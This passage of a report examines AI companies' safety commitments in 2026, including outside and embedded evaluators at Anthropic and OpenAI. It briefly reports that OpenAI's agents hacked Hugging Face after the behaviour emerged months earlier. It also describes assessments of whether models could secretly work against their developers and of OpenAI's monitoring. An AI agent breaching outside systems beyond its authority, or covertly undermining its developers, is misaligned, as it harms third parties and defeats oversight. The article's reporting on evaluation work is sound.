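A pause also leaves the balance between safety and capability research unchanged once it ends, unless the company moves people or computing power as well. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic did move people, seconding 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Unlike a list of safety teams, this figure shows that people left product work. But a secondment is temporary, and security is only one part of safety.

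### Evaluators inside the companies

The commitment to admit outside evaluators could hurt a company more than a short pause would, because it lets people who don't answer to the company find and publish embarrassing facts. In September Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. That month the companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

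The review of the Hugging Face breach shows why access matters. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They wrote 91 pages on that week, but their review did not cover May, when the behaviour first emerged, or most of the weeks in which OpenAI missed or ignored the warning signs. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own report for those periods.

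Anthropic has begun to fulfil its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture's independence is doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should assess it. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. This is a large sum, but it does not show what share of either company's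 spending goes to safety.

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and plans a second assessment of its monitoring.
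- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI with more restricted access than an employee's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can explain publicly how these restrictions limited its work, so readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

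In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme falls short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI linked the scheme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than an independent assessment. But he accepted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this, and hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

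At the end of November, the arrangements were too new to show whether the companies would tolerate unfavorable findings. Apollo's four months will end in March 2027 if they began with the announcement.

Evaluators could also help answer the question that the scorecards leave open. Anthropic says that it can let evaluators see some information that it can't publish for commercial reasons, such as information about computing power. An evaluator with that access could report what percentage of the company's computing power goes to safety without revealing the total. The four assessments at OpenAI look for misbehaviour in models and for gaps in the company's tests and monitoring. They do not cover how the company divides its resources.
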